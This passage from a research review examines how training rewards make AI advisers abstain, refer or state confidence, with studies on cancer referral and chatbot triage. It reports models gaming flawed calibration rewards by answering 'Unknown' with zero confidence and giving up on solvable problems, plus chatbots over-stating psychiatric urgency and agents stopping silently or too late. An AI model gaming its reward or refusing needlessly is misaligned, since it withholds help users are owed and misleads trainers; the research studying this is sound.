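A more capable model lost much less. Without a penalty, Qwen3.5-4B got 88.5% of difficult competition maths problems right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.3% and lowered right answers by less than one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.8%, but right answers fell to 62.9%.

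Mohamadi and colleagues also checked whether the copies declined the right questions, by measuring the unpenalized copy's accuracy on them. The unpenalized copy was right on 34% of the maths problems that the penalty-1 copy declined, compared with 88% overall. It was right on 38% of the declined medical questions, compared with 50% overall. So the medical copy was much less selective, and gave up nearly four right answers for every six wrong ones it avoided. A small model may have little internal sign of doubt when it recalls medical facts.

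The prompts also stated the penalty, but this had little effect without the training. Before the penalty training, raising the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 5 changed the medical model's abstention rate from 6.6% to 5.9%. Eleven larger models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never chose "I don't know" on MedQA, even with a stated penalty of 100.

A developer can also use the copies in sequence, giving each question to the strictest copy first and passing it to the next strictest if that copy declines. On the maths problems, a sequence of the four penalized copies got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, with an average of 1.5 attempts per problem. This is hardly better than the penalty-1 copy alone, which got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong with one attempt.

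TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same reward with the penalty fixed at 1. The resulting model has a 50% threshold for every question, which is probably too low for questions about chest pain. Raising the threshold would mean training another model.

### Stated confidence plus a mark for being right

A model that states its confidence can be used at every threshold, because a simple program can hide any answer whose stated confidence is too low for the question. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), by Damani and colleagues, trains models to state their confidence. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. An answer given with 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if it is right and loses 0.49 if it is wrong.

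Suppose a model is right with probability p and states a confidence of q. If it receives one mark for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, minus its Brier score, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model still does best by honestly stating p, which gives an average reward of p². Accuracy is also rewarded, since an honest model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy raises its average reward from 0.25 to 0.64.

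The balance between the two parts matters. The table shows the average reward for an honest answer under RLCR and two variants, and the reward for a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | With the Brier score doubled | Brier score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.21 |
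| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 |

If the reward is only the Brier score, a model can get the best possible score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. RLCR also rewards correct answers, so a deliberately wrong answer never has a higher expected reward than the model's best guess. If RLCR's Brier penalty were doubled, the deliberately wrong answer would have the higher expected reward whenever the best guess was less than 50% likely to be right.

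In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would exploit these incentives. They trained small models with different rewards on maths problems and on questions about supplied texts, some of which lacked the relevant passage. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B).

| Reward | Easy text questions | Hard text questions | Easy problems from DeepMath |
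|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| With the Brier score doubled | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RLCR kept accuracy close to that of a model trained only to answer correctly. With the Brier score doubled, the model gave up most often on hard questions, where giving up gained it the most reward. By the end of training, models that exploited such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But doubling the Brier score made almost no difference to accuracy on BigMath, another set of maths problems, so models do not always exploit a flawed reward.

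Giving up isn't always bad in an AI adviser, because a user may prefer "Unknown" to an answer that is probably wrong. The result on DeepMath is more worrying, because the model could have learned to solve about half of the easy problems. Doubling the Brier score sets the same 50% threshold as a penalty of 1, and the model probably started below it, so it had a reason to stop trying before it improved. Mohamadi and colleagues reduced this risk by first training their medical and maths models without a penalty for wrong answers.

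Another reward that Tan and colleagues tested is almost the same as the rule Karlsson and Lunander derived for examinations. Under both, a right answer earns the stated confidence, and the penalties for a wrong answer on four-option questions differ by a constant of about 0.05. On three of the four datasets, accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the model trained only to be right, but on easy DeepMath problems it fell from 53% to 33%. This reward gives models no reason to be deliberately wrong, so accuracy may have fallen because the steep penalties for confident errors made training harder.

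The certainty-based marks used at UCL would also create no incentive for deliberate errors. An honest answer earns at least p marks on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns nothing at best. Tan and colleagues did not include them in their comparison.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) also found that RLCR had little effect on accuracy. Across eight benchmarks, the smaller model was right 57.4% of the time with RLCR and 58.2% when trained only to be right. For the larger model, the figures were 64.2% and 64.0%.

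In theory, one model that states its confidence perfectly could replace a set of copies trained with different fixed penalties. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the RLCR reward is twice the score a model would get if a program hid its answers below a confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. In practice, the copies did better when the penalty for errors was high. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a single RLCR model with their copies on the maths problems, using the matching threshold for each penalty. With a penalty of 1, the two approaches were nearly equal. With a penalty of 10, both answered less than 3% of the problems wrongly, but the RLCR model got 42.7% right and the copy trained for that penalty got 62.9%.

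Rounding may explain part of this difference. The RLCR model that He and colleagues examined gave confidence scores only in steps of 10 percentage points. If the RLCR model in the maths comparison did the same, a 91% threshold would have hidden every answer with a score of 90%.

### How training can lose the size of a penalty

A single model that answers or declines according to a threshold in the prompt would be more convenient. The developer could ask for 95% on chest pain and 60% on pillows. Jiayun Wu and colleagues tried to train such a model in 2025 with a method called Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT). They put a different threshold in each training question and set the penalty to match, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning from so many thresholds at once.

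He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm that ERT and TruthRL both use. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each response's reward, as in the earlier example of four replies about chest pain. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose an AI adviser answers a question eight times and gets it right six times. With a threshold of 50%, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1, so the average reward is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The reward for each wrong answer is 1.5 below the average, which becomes −1.73 when divided by the standard deviation of 0.87. The table repeats the calculation for stricter thresholds.

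| Threshold | Penalty | Group average | Wrong answer minus average | Standard deviation | Final figure: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.87 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| 80% | 4 | −0.25 | −3.75 | 2.17 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.5 | −7.5 | 4.33 | +0.58 / −1.73 |

The final figures are the same in every row because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor as the distance from the average. The same is true of any group with only two kinds of outcome, such as wrong answers and abstentions. If all eight responses get the same reward, the group contributes nothing to training. The size of the penalty can matter only when a group includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare in training with the ERT reward and became rarer. Using groups of 16 did not solve the problem.

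This also affects a fixed penalty. Under GRPO, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 would leave the training signal exactly the same in most groups. The model could still learn that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of the algorithm that leaves out the division, which is probably one reason their copies behaved so differently.

### Two repairs, and what they achieved

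RLEC, the method He and colleagues propose, makes two changes. First, it subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a wrong answer in the example counts as −1.5 at a threshold of 50% and −7.5 at 90%. This restores the effect of the penalty, but at a threshold of 99% the penalty would be 99, and a few questions with thresholds that high could outweigh everything else the model was learning.

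The other change therefore shrinks the rewards for strict thresholds as training goes on. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9 at the start of training, but by the end a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. Because both numbers shrink by the same factor, answering still has a positive expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is above 90%.

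The shrinking has to be gradual. When rewards are fully shrunk, a right answer earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one at every threshold, so a group with only right and wrong answers again gives no information about the threshold. When He and colleagues used fully shrunk rewards from the start, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds. Without any shrinking, it learned to distinguish them early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

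They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths and reading questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the requested threshold rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ERT and TruthRL barely changed. RLEC is a clear improvement, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy would have got only 81%.

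The model met every target on school-level maths problems and missed its targets mostly on questions that depend on memory. On short factual questions from SimpleQA, of which it could answer less than 5% correctly, its accuracy when answering was 38 percentage points below the target on average. A larger, 30-billion-parameter version came very close to the targets across all questions combined but still fell 37 points short on SimpleQA. Medical and legal advice depends heavily on remembered facts, so this weakness matters more for an AI adviser than the success in maths.

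Dividing by the standard deviation may not be the only reason earlier attempts failed. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one maths model with varying penalties in its prompts, using their algorithm without the division. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty increased, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. They trained it for 150 steps, whereas RLEC's settings imply almost 600, so it may have needed more training.

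In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with Qwen3-14B. They also left out the division, but used fully shrunken rewards throughout. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control model whose reward did not depend on the requested threshold. Matching the reward to the threshold therefore had no visible benefit. This fits He and colleagues' explanation, although each model was trained on only 504 questions.

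They had more success with a separate model that judged whether each answer was right and hid answers that scored below the threshold. On the trivia set TriviaQA, this selector let through answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the original model's judgement, let through 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On a second set of factual questions, NQ-Open, the selector did better than the filter on average but still scored below zero, so a system that declined every question would have scored higher.

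### Whether open models obey stated scoring rules

A developer could avoid this training if existing models followed a scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that they barely responded to the threshold.

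As in Kalai and colleagues' test, the prompts offered partial credit for abstaining, equal to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored lower than if they had abstained every time. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with their answer or with "I abstain", and the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. With this line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

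The 91% came mostly from the models responding to the suggested wording rather than becoming careful. Without the extra line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose. One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, declining at one threshold but answering at a higher one.

Poor knowledge of their own accuracy cannot fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right and asked whether to give it, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. If the probability is 80%, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

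Training on the rule helped a little. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to make the right decision at two thresholds, but the model did not follow other thresholds consistently. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose but still failed a test Moon had set in advance. Moon did not test RLEC, and much larger models may do better. But before relying on a stated threshold, a developer should ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that the answers change in the right direction.

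### What each reward needs

| | Fixed penalty | Stated confidence | Threshold in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Reinforced Hesitation, TruthRL | RLCR | ERT, RLEC |
| Models needed for five thresholds | Five | One | One |
| What the developer sets for training | A penalty the model is good enough to cope with | A Brier score that doesn't outweigh the mark for being right | A range of thresholds, and rewards that keep their effect in training |
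| What the adviser needs in use | Nothing more | A rule for hiding doubtful answers, or a user who can interpret the figure | A suitable threshold in every prompt |
| Main weakness in the tests | Declines nearly everything if the penalty is too high | Loses many right answers at very strict thresholds | Falls short of strict thresholds, especially on remembered facts |

All of these rewards need an answer key, and most professional advice doesn't have one. For example, nobody can write a key that settles whether a client should accept a settlement that would let her avoid a stressful trial.

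Answer keys can be unreliable even for simple factual questions. Terven and colleagues used a program that accepted an answer only if it matched the wording of a listed one. They reviewed 62 responses that the program had marked wrong and found that 40 were right. ChatGPT proposed the verdicts in this review and a person checked them. The 62 responses were not chosen to be representative, so the overall error rate is probably different. In the maths experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, between 10% and 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the key only in notation.

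Mistakes in the answer key do more damage when the penalty for a wrong answer is high. Suppose a key wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, and the penalty is 9. A model that is always right would average 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0 marks, the same as if it declined every question. Keys for professional judgements would probably be even less reliable, given how often the two physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' study disagreed.

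## Scoring the decision to refer

The training rewards tried so far, like the AI tests with penalties, give a bare "I don't know" as much credit as a useful referral. To reward good referral, a developer must score whether the case needed referring and whether the adviser referred it helpfully. Research on suspected cancer is a good place to start because England has a published threshold for referral and records of what happened to millions of patients.

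### The cost-based referral threshold

Suppose a woman sees her general practitioner (GP) about a symptom that is usually harmless but occasionally means cancer. If she has cancer, an urgent referral brings a benefit, b. If she doesn't, it does some harm, h, because she worries, has an unpleasant test and takes an appointment that someone else needed. When her chance of having cancer is p, referral does more good than harm on average if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h. That is true when p is above h/(h + b), the *referral threshold*.

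The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026), a guideline on which patients GPs in England should refer urgently. NICE based its urgent referrals for adults on a 3% chance of cancer. If h/(h + b) is 0.03, b is about 32 times h, so the guideline implies that missing one cancer is about as bad as making 32 needless referrals. It also implies that a GP should decide against an urgent referral only when more than 97% sure that the patient does not have cancer. An examination with a penalty of 32 marks for a wrong answer would set the same threshold.

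The figure of 32 comes from a 3% threshold that NICE's committee agreed on rather than calculated, after considering the expense and clinical drawbacks of more referrals. Few recommendations in NICE's previous guideline had covered risks below 5%, which implies a weight of 19, and the committee wanted to improve diagnosis. NICE's *Stakeholder consultation comments table* calls the choice of 3% a consensus and a pragmatic approach. Pulse's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, an opinion piece in a magazine for GPs, objected that the committee gave no convincing argument for applying a 3% threshold to simple combinations of symptoms when more sophisticated risk assessments were possible.

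NICE recommends referring children and young people at risks below the 3% threshold, without giving a figure, and does not use the threshold for tests that GPs can routinely order themselves, such as blood tests and chest X-rays. A developer would also need different weights for different problems. Even a rough weight is useful if it is written down, because doctors can then argue about whether it should be 20 or 50.

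### Comparing two doctors

Suppose two doctors see the same 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have cancer. Doctor A refers 100 patients. Doctor B refers the same 100 and another 100.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | B's extra referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients referred | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Cancers found | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Share of referrals with cancer | 7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Share of cancers referred | 70% | 90% | – |

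Doctor A has the higher share of referrals with cancer, but Doctor B referred a higher share of the cancers. The last column shows that only 2% of B's extra referrals had cancer. That is below NICE's 3% threshold, so by NICE's weighting the extra referrals did more harm than good. The next table scores each doctor by multiplying the number of cancers found by the weight of a missed cancer, then subtracting the number of needless referrals.

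| Weight of a missed cancer | Referral threshold | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 40 | −20 |
| 32 | 3% | 131 | 97 |
| 49 | 2% | 250 | 250 |
| 99 | 1% | 600 | 700 |

B is the better doctor only if a missed cancer is worse than 49 needless referrals. Even with NICE's weight of 32, some of B's extra referrals may have been right. If 40 of the extra patients each had a 4% chance of cancer and the other 60 each had less than 1%, the best policy would be to refer only the 40.

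A referral rate alone doesn't show whether a doctor referred the right patients. A doctor who picked 100 patients at random would have the same 10% referral rate as A but would find about one cancer. The studies of doctors with low tolerance for uncertainty had the same problem, because they counted tests without checking which patients needed them. The share of referrals with cancer can also mislead by itself, since a doctor who referred only two obvious cases would score 100% and miss the other eight.

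### Referral rates and deaths from cancer

Researchers can use English records to calculate two rates for each GP practice. The *conversion rate* is the share of its urgent referrals that turn out to be cancer, and the *detection rate* is the share of its cancers that came through urgent referral. Møller, Gildea and colleagues (2015), in *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality*, compared these rates with deaths among 215,284 cancer patients from 2009. Patients had a 4% lower death rate than the middle group if their practice had a high detection rate and also made many urgent referrals for its patients' age and sex. Patients of practices that made little use of urgent referral had a 7% higher death rate than the middle group. This amounts to about 47% of patients dying within four years in the high group, 49% in the middle group and 52% in the low group.

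Conversion rates, the share of a doctor's referrals that lead to a cancer diagnosis, had no link with mortality. Ranking doctors by this measure therefore seems to reward the wrong thing if the aim is to keep patients alive.

*Association between use of urgent suspected cancer referral and mortality* (Round, Gildea and colleagues, 2020) found much the same among 1.4 million cancer patients diagnosed between 2011 and 2015. The fifth of practices that referred most used the urgent pathway about twice as much as the fifth that referred least, and their cancer patients had a 4% lower death rate. Earlier stage at diagnosis could account for about half of the difference. Bowel cancer patients at high-referring practices also had a lower death rate, but earlier stage at diagnosis did not explain it.

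Neither study proves that more referral saves lives. A patient diagnosed two months earlier survives two months longer after diagnosis even if she dies on the same day. Practices that refer more may also find more slow-growing cancers that would never have killed anyone, which lowers the death rate among their cancer patients. This may partly explain why Round and colleagues found the largest difference, 12%, for prostate cancer. High-referring practices could also be better in other ways.

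Both studies followed only people with cancer, so they cannot show the burden of the extra referrals on everyone else. NIHR, a public funder of health research, notes in its summary of the later study that the economic effects of a lower threshold still need to be studied. The results are a reason to worry about low referral rates, but they cannot establish whether the threshold should be 3%, 2% or 1%.

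### Chance, case mix and the doctor

Referral rates differ between practices by far more than chance can explain. In the data that Round and colleagues used, the average practice made about 770 urgent referrals in five years. Chance would usually change a total that size by less than 10%, but the top fifth of practices had twice the referral rate of the bottom fifth.

Detection rates are much noisier because each is based only on a practice's cancer cases, which averaged about 28 in the 2009 data. If every practice had the same underlying 43% chance of detecting each cancer through urgent referral, chance alone would have put the typical detection rate at about 34% in the bottom third of practices and 52% in the top third. The actual figures were 33% and 54%. This calculation somewhat overstates the role of chance because it ignores the fact that rates fluctuate less in large practices, but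 we can clearly learn little about most practices from one year's detection rate.

The problem is worse for individual doctors. A doctor who refers 80% of cancers in the long run will refer seven or fewer out of ten cancers about a third of the time, and nine or ten slightly more often. A developer can avoid this by testing an AI adviser on thousands of cases.

Patients also differ between practices. The referral figures allow for age and sex but not for other factors, such as smoking. NICE says that differences between populations cannot fully explain the variation in referral. Wiering, Lyratzopoulos and colleagues provide better evidence in *Concordance with urgent referral guidelines* (2021), a study of 48,715 patients with one of six warning signs, such as a breast lump or rectal bleeding, for which the guideline recommends urgent referral. They estimated how much clinicians differed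 after allowing for each patient's symptom, age, sex, deprivation, other illnesses and history of cancer.

Substantial differences between clinicians remained. By these estimates, a patient with a 40% chance of an urgent referral from an average clinician would have a chance of about 29% to 52% across the middle 95% of clinicians. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the doctor.

### Patients whom nobody refers

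Doctor A will learn from specialists' letters that 93 of the 100 patients she referred did not have cancer. She will not learn about the three cancers among the 900 patients she did not refer unless those patients come back. A grader with the same records would count 93 apparent mistakes and miss the three serious ones, and would train a model to refer less.

Wiering and colleagues avoided this problem by linking GP records to the national cancer register. Only 40% of their patients received an urgent referral within two weeks. Of the 29,045 who did not, 1,047 (3.6%) were diagnosed with cancer within a year, above NICE's 3% threshold for referral. The rate was 9.5% among those with anaemia. Not all of these cases were mistakes, because the study counted any cancer, including ones unrelated to the symptom, and some patients may have had a slower referral or turned one down.

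A developer could ask doctors to check a sample of the cases that an AI adviser did not refer. For rare conditions, a random sample would have to be large. If they checked a random 100 of doctor A's 900 patients, there would be a 70% chance of finding none of the three cancers. Checking borderline cases more often would help.

Another option is to train on past cases with known outcomes. These would have to include patients the original doctor did not refer, like those in the linked records, because a training set built from referral letters would leave out every patient no doctor thought to refer.

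### Lawyers who keep the work

A lawyer who sends a client to a specialist usually loses the fee. In *Into uncharted waters*, Cook (2018) reports that Scottish solicitors' insurance claims still arise from "dabbling", or working outside a firm's expertise. Cook, who handled risk management for the broker of that insurance, says insurers often see firms take on such work because the fee is attractive. Other causes include pressure from clients, favours for friends, taking over an absent colleague's file, and jobs that grow into unfamiliar areas.

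In one of her cases, a client asked a solicitor who had advised him on property to draft a shareholders' agreement for his new company. The solicitor suggested using someone else, but the client refused because of the cost and delay. The agreement did not cover what would happen if an employee with shares left. When one did, on bad terms, the company could not recover the shares. In another case, a commercial solicitor updated the performance targets in an employee share scheme without realising that the job now involved a different field, and put the scheme's tax status at risk.

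The first solicitor saw that someone else should do the work but did it anyway, while the second didn't notice. Better calibration might help an AI adviser avoid the second mistake. To avoid the first, it would have to keep recommending a specialist even when the user says they can't afford one, perhaps while suggesting cheaper sources of help.

Cook gives no figures. Insurers mainly hear about work that went wrong, so lawyers who learned a new field properly would not appear in the claims. The article is decent evidence that dabbling persists, but it cannot show how common dabbling is or how much of it is due to the fee.

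An AI model has no fee to lose, but right-or-wrong grading creates a similar incentive to keep the work, because a referral earns nothing.

### How health chatbots judge urgency

The best-known test of AI referral evaluated ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. For each version, it had to choose one of four levels of urgency. The table shows its answers to the cases with a single correct level.

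| Correct level | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% miss rate comes from only two conditions, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. It underestimated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In 128 other answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, it always chose the emergency department. It seems to have recognised dramatic emergencies and missed ones where the patient was stable but could get worse. In the asthma cases, it often treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a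 reassuring sign.

More information did not always help. All five times the system missed ketoacidosis, the message included test results and vital signs, some of which the system described as reassuring. But when it had such measurements, it sent 34% of the people who could have stayed at home to a doctor, compared with 95% when it did not.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 basic cases on six other models and varied the format. The original test required a single-letter answer and did not let the chatbot ask questions first. The table shows how often the models' answers to the asthma and ketoacidosis cases counted as not urgent enough.

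| Message | Answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |

Much of the difference comes from how the graders converted free text into a level of urgency. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The graders were language models instructed to score the main recommendation, so they counted this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to find out or watch for. A doctor checked 23 answers and rated 20 safe. The models may also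 have given different advice in different formats, and the experiment cannot fully separate this from the effect of the grading.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend multi-turn tests in which the patient's replies are written in advance. The same format would also suit a reward. The grader could let the adviser ask about the glucose reading, supply a high one, and then score the final recommendation.

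In psychiatry, chatbots make the opposite mistake far more often. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 cases, again with four levels of urgency. In 763 of their 786 errors, the chatbots recommended care that was too urgent. The other 23 errors were missed emergencies (5.5% of 415), for which they recommended care within 24–48 hours. They did worst on patients who should be seen within a week, getting 19.6% right.

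The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in similar ways but differed mainly in their thresholds for each urgency level. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more, just as doctor B found more cancers by making more needless referrals. When the researchers shifted each chatbot's thresholds, it became more accurate without missing more emergencies, although they tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases. A developer may therefore be able to fix much of the problem by choosing better thresholds, without teaching the model more psychiatry.

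Stated confidence would not have helped to find the errors, because the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. The answer key was uncertain in places, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Real conversations are probably harder, because language models wrote both the cases and the patients' messages, and the messages contained all the relevant facts.

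### Agents that should stop and say so

An AI agent is a model that can use tools to take actions, such as booking travel or editing files. For an agent, a good referral means stopping before it does damage and telling the user what is wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should go ahead with one and stop on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets every pair wrong.

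The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some models stopped too late. For example, an agent might cancel a flight, find no suitable replacement, and only then report the problem to the traveller, who now has no flight.

An agent also fails this test if it stops silently; it has to refuse openly or ask for clarification. On one task, different models produced all four combinations of acting or not and openly abstaining or not, and only those that held back and said so passed. Silence from an AI adviser would be just as harmful if the user assumed it was dealing with the problem.

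*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that a good pause must name what is missing and lead to a clarifying question, a limited check or a handoff to someone else. If a manager tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian enforced such pauses with software outside the model. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, this blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, but only 75% to 92% of authorised tasks remained usable.

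### A reward for referral

A complete referral includes where to go, how soon, why, and what to do in the meantime. The table gives examples for the man with chest pain and for an employee whose company wants her to sign a settlement agreement by Friday.

| Part | Chest pain after a hip replacement | Settlement agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Emergency department, by ambulance | An employment solicitor |
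| Urgency | Now | Before Friday |
| Reason | New chest pain two days after surgery could be a clot or a heart attack | Signing may give up the right to bring a claim |
| Interim advice | Don't drive, and keep your phone with you | Don't sign yet, and keep all the letters |

A response that says only "Please consult a professional" would earn almost no credit under this scheme, because it leaves out every useful detail. The reason given for a referral should mention a fact from the user's message, so that a stock phrase about being an AI earns no credit.

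The developer also has to combine these parts with the threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For suspected cancer, a complete referral could earn 32 points if the patient needed it and lose 1 if she didn't, while keeping the case earns 0 either way. The model should then refer when the chance of cancer is above 1/33, or about 3%. The grader could deduct 2 points for each part missing from a needed referral. A needed referral that says only "see someone" would still earn 24 points, so the threshold would rise only to 4%.

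Bonuses would be riskier than deductions. Suppose the grader instead added 2 points for each part, whether or not the patient needed the referral. A needless referral with all four parts would then earn 8 − 1 = 7 points, and the model would learn to write thorough referrals for questions that don't need them.

A wrong destination or urgency sometimes has to count as a missed referral. If the adviser tells the man with chest pain to see his GP next week, it should not get most of the points for giving a clear reason and sensible interim advice. Leaving the reason out of an otherwise correct referral is much less serious, because he would still get to hospital.

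Even if the reward penalizes a missed cancer more than a needless referral, the training algorithm can remove that difference. GRPO compares several responses to the same case and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, so the two errors would count about equally. The developer should leave out that division.

The mix of training cases also matters. If half of the patients with a cough in the training data have cancer, the model will learn that a cough means a 50% risk and refer nearly everyone who has one. Cases should appear in the training data about as often as they do in practice, or the developer should weight them to compensate. Pairs like those in the agent test are safer to use after training, to check whether the model refers the right patient of the two.

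## Whether asking for reflection before answering reduces errors

A doctor or an AI adviser might refer the right cases more often if they thought again before committing to an answer. Medical educators have tested this with a procedure called *deliberate reflection*, and many language models now write long chains of reasoning before answering. The extra thinking can improve accuracy on hard problems, but it seems to help much less with recognizing when to doubt the answer.

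### Deliberate reflection on one case

Mamede and Schmidt (2022), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, describe the procedure as a written exercise:

1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be there if it were right, but are not.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4, then do the same for any others.
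6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

Their example is a 48-year-old man who came to an emergency department after a sudden attack of coughing, breathlessness and chest tightness on the stairs. He had had two similar attacks during physical work that month, and both had passed within hours. He had smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years. He was wheezing, and his blood oxygen was low during the attack but normal afterwards. The table gives part of a fourth-year student's answer.

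| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but absent | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, attacks after exercise, low oxygen | Age at onset, no allergies | Slow breathing out | 1 |
| Clot in the lung | Breathlessness, tight chest, smoking | Clear X-ray, normal neck veins | Coughing up blood, risk factors for clots | 2 |
| Chronic lung disease from smoking | Long history of smoking, middle age, low oxygen | Symptoms come and go | Constant cough, quieter breath sounds | 3 |

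The student counted low oxygen in favour of asthma and chronic lung disease but not in favour of a clot, which also lowers oxygen. The student counted the clear X-ray against a clot, although someone with a clot can have a normal X-ray. The procedure led the student to list a clot, but the student lacked the knowledge to weigh the evidence for it.

### What the trials found

Reflection helps most when a case is hard but still within the doctor's knowledge. *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008) found that reflection improved diagnoses of complex, unusual cases but made no difference to simple ones. In a later trial that Mamede and Schmidt describe, reflection raised residents' accuracy by more than 35% on complex cases and again made no difference on simple ones. Medical students in the same trial did better on simple cases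 when they reflected than when they gave the first diagnosis that came to mind, but they did worse on complex ones.

Reflection can also undo the effect of a misleading experience. In one experiment, residents read a Wikipedia page about Legionnaires' disease or Q fever. Hours later, they misdiagnosed similar-looking diseases more often than residents who had not read the page. After they reflected on the cases, their accuracy rose to the other group's level. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic education, reports a trial in which 79 residents diagnosed written cases that came with another doctor's suggested diagnosis. With reflection, they accepted 17.6% of the misleading suggestions, down from 25.9%. When the suggestion was correct, reflection raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%, so they were not simply rejecting more suggestions.

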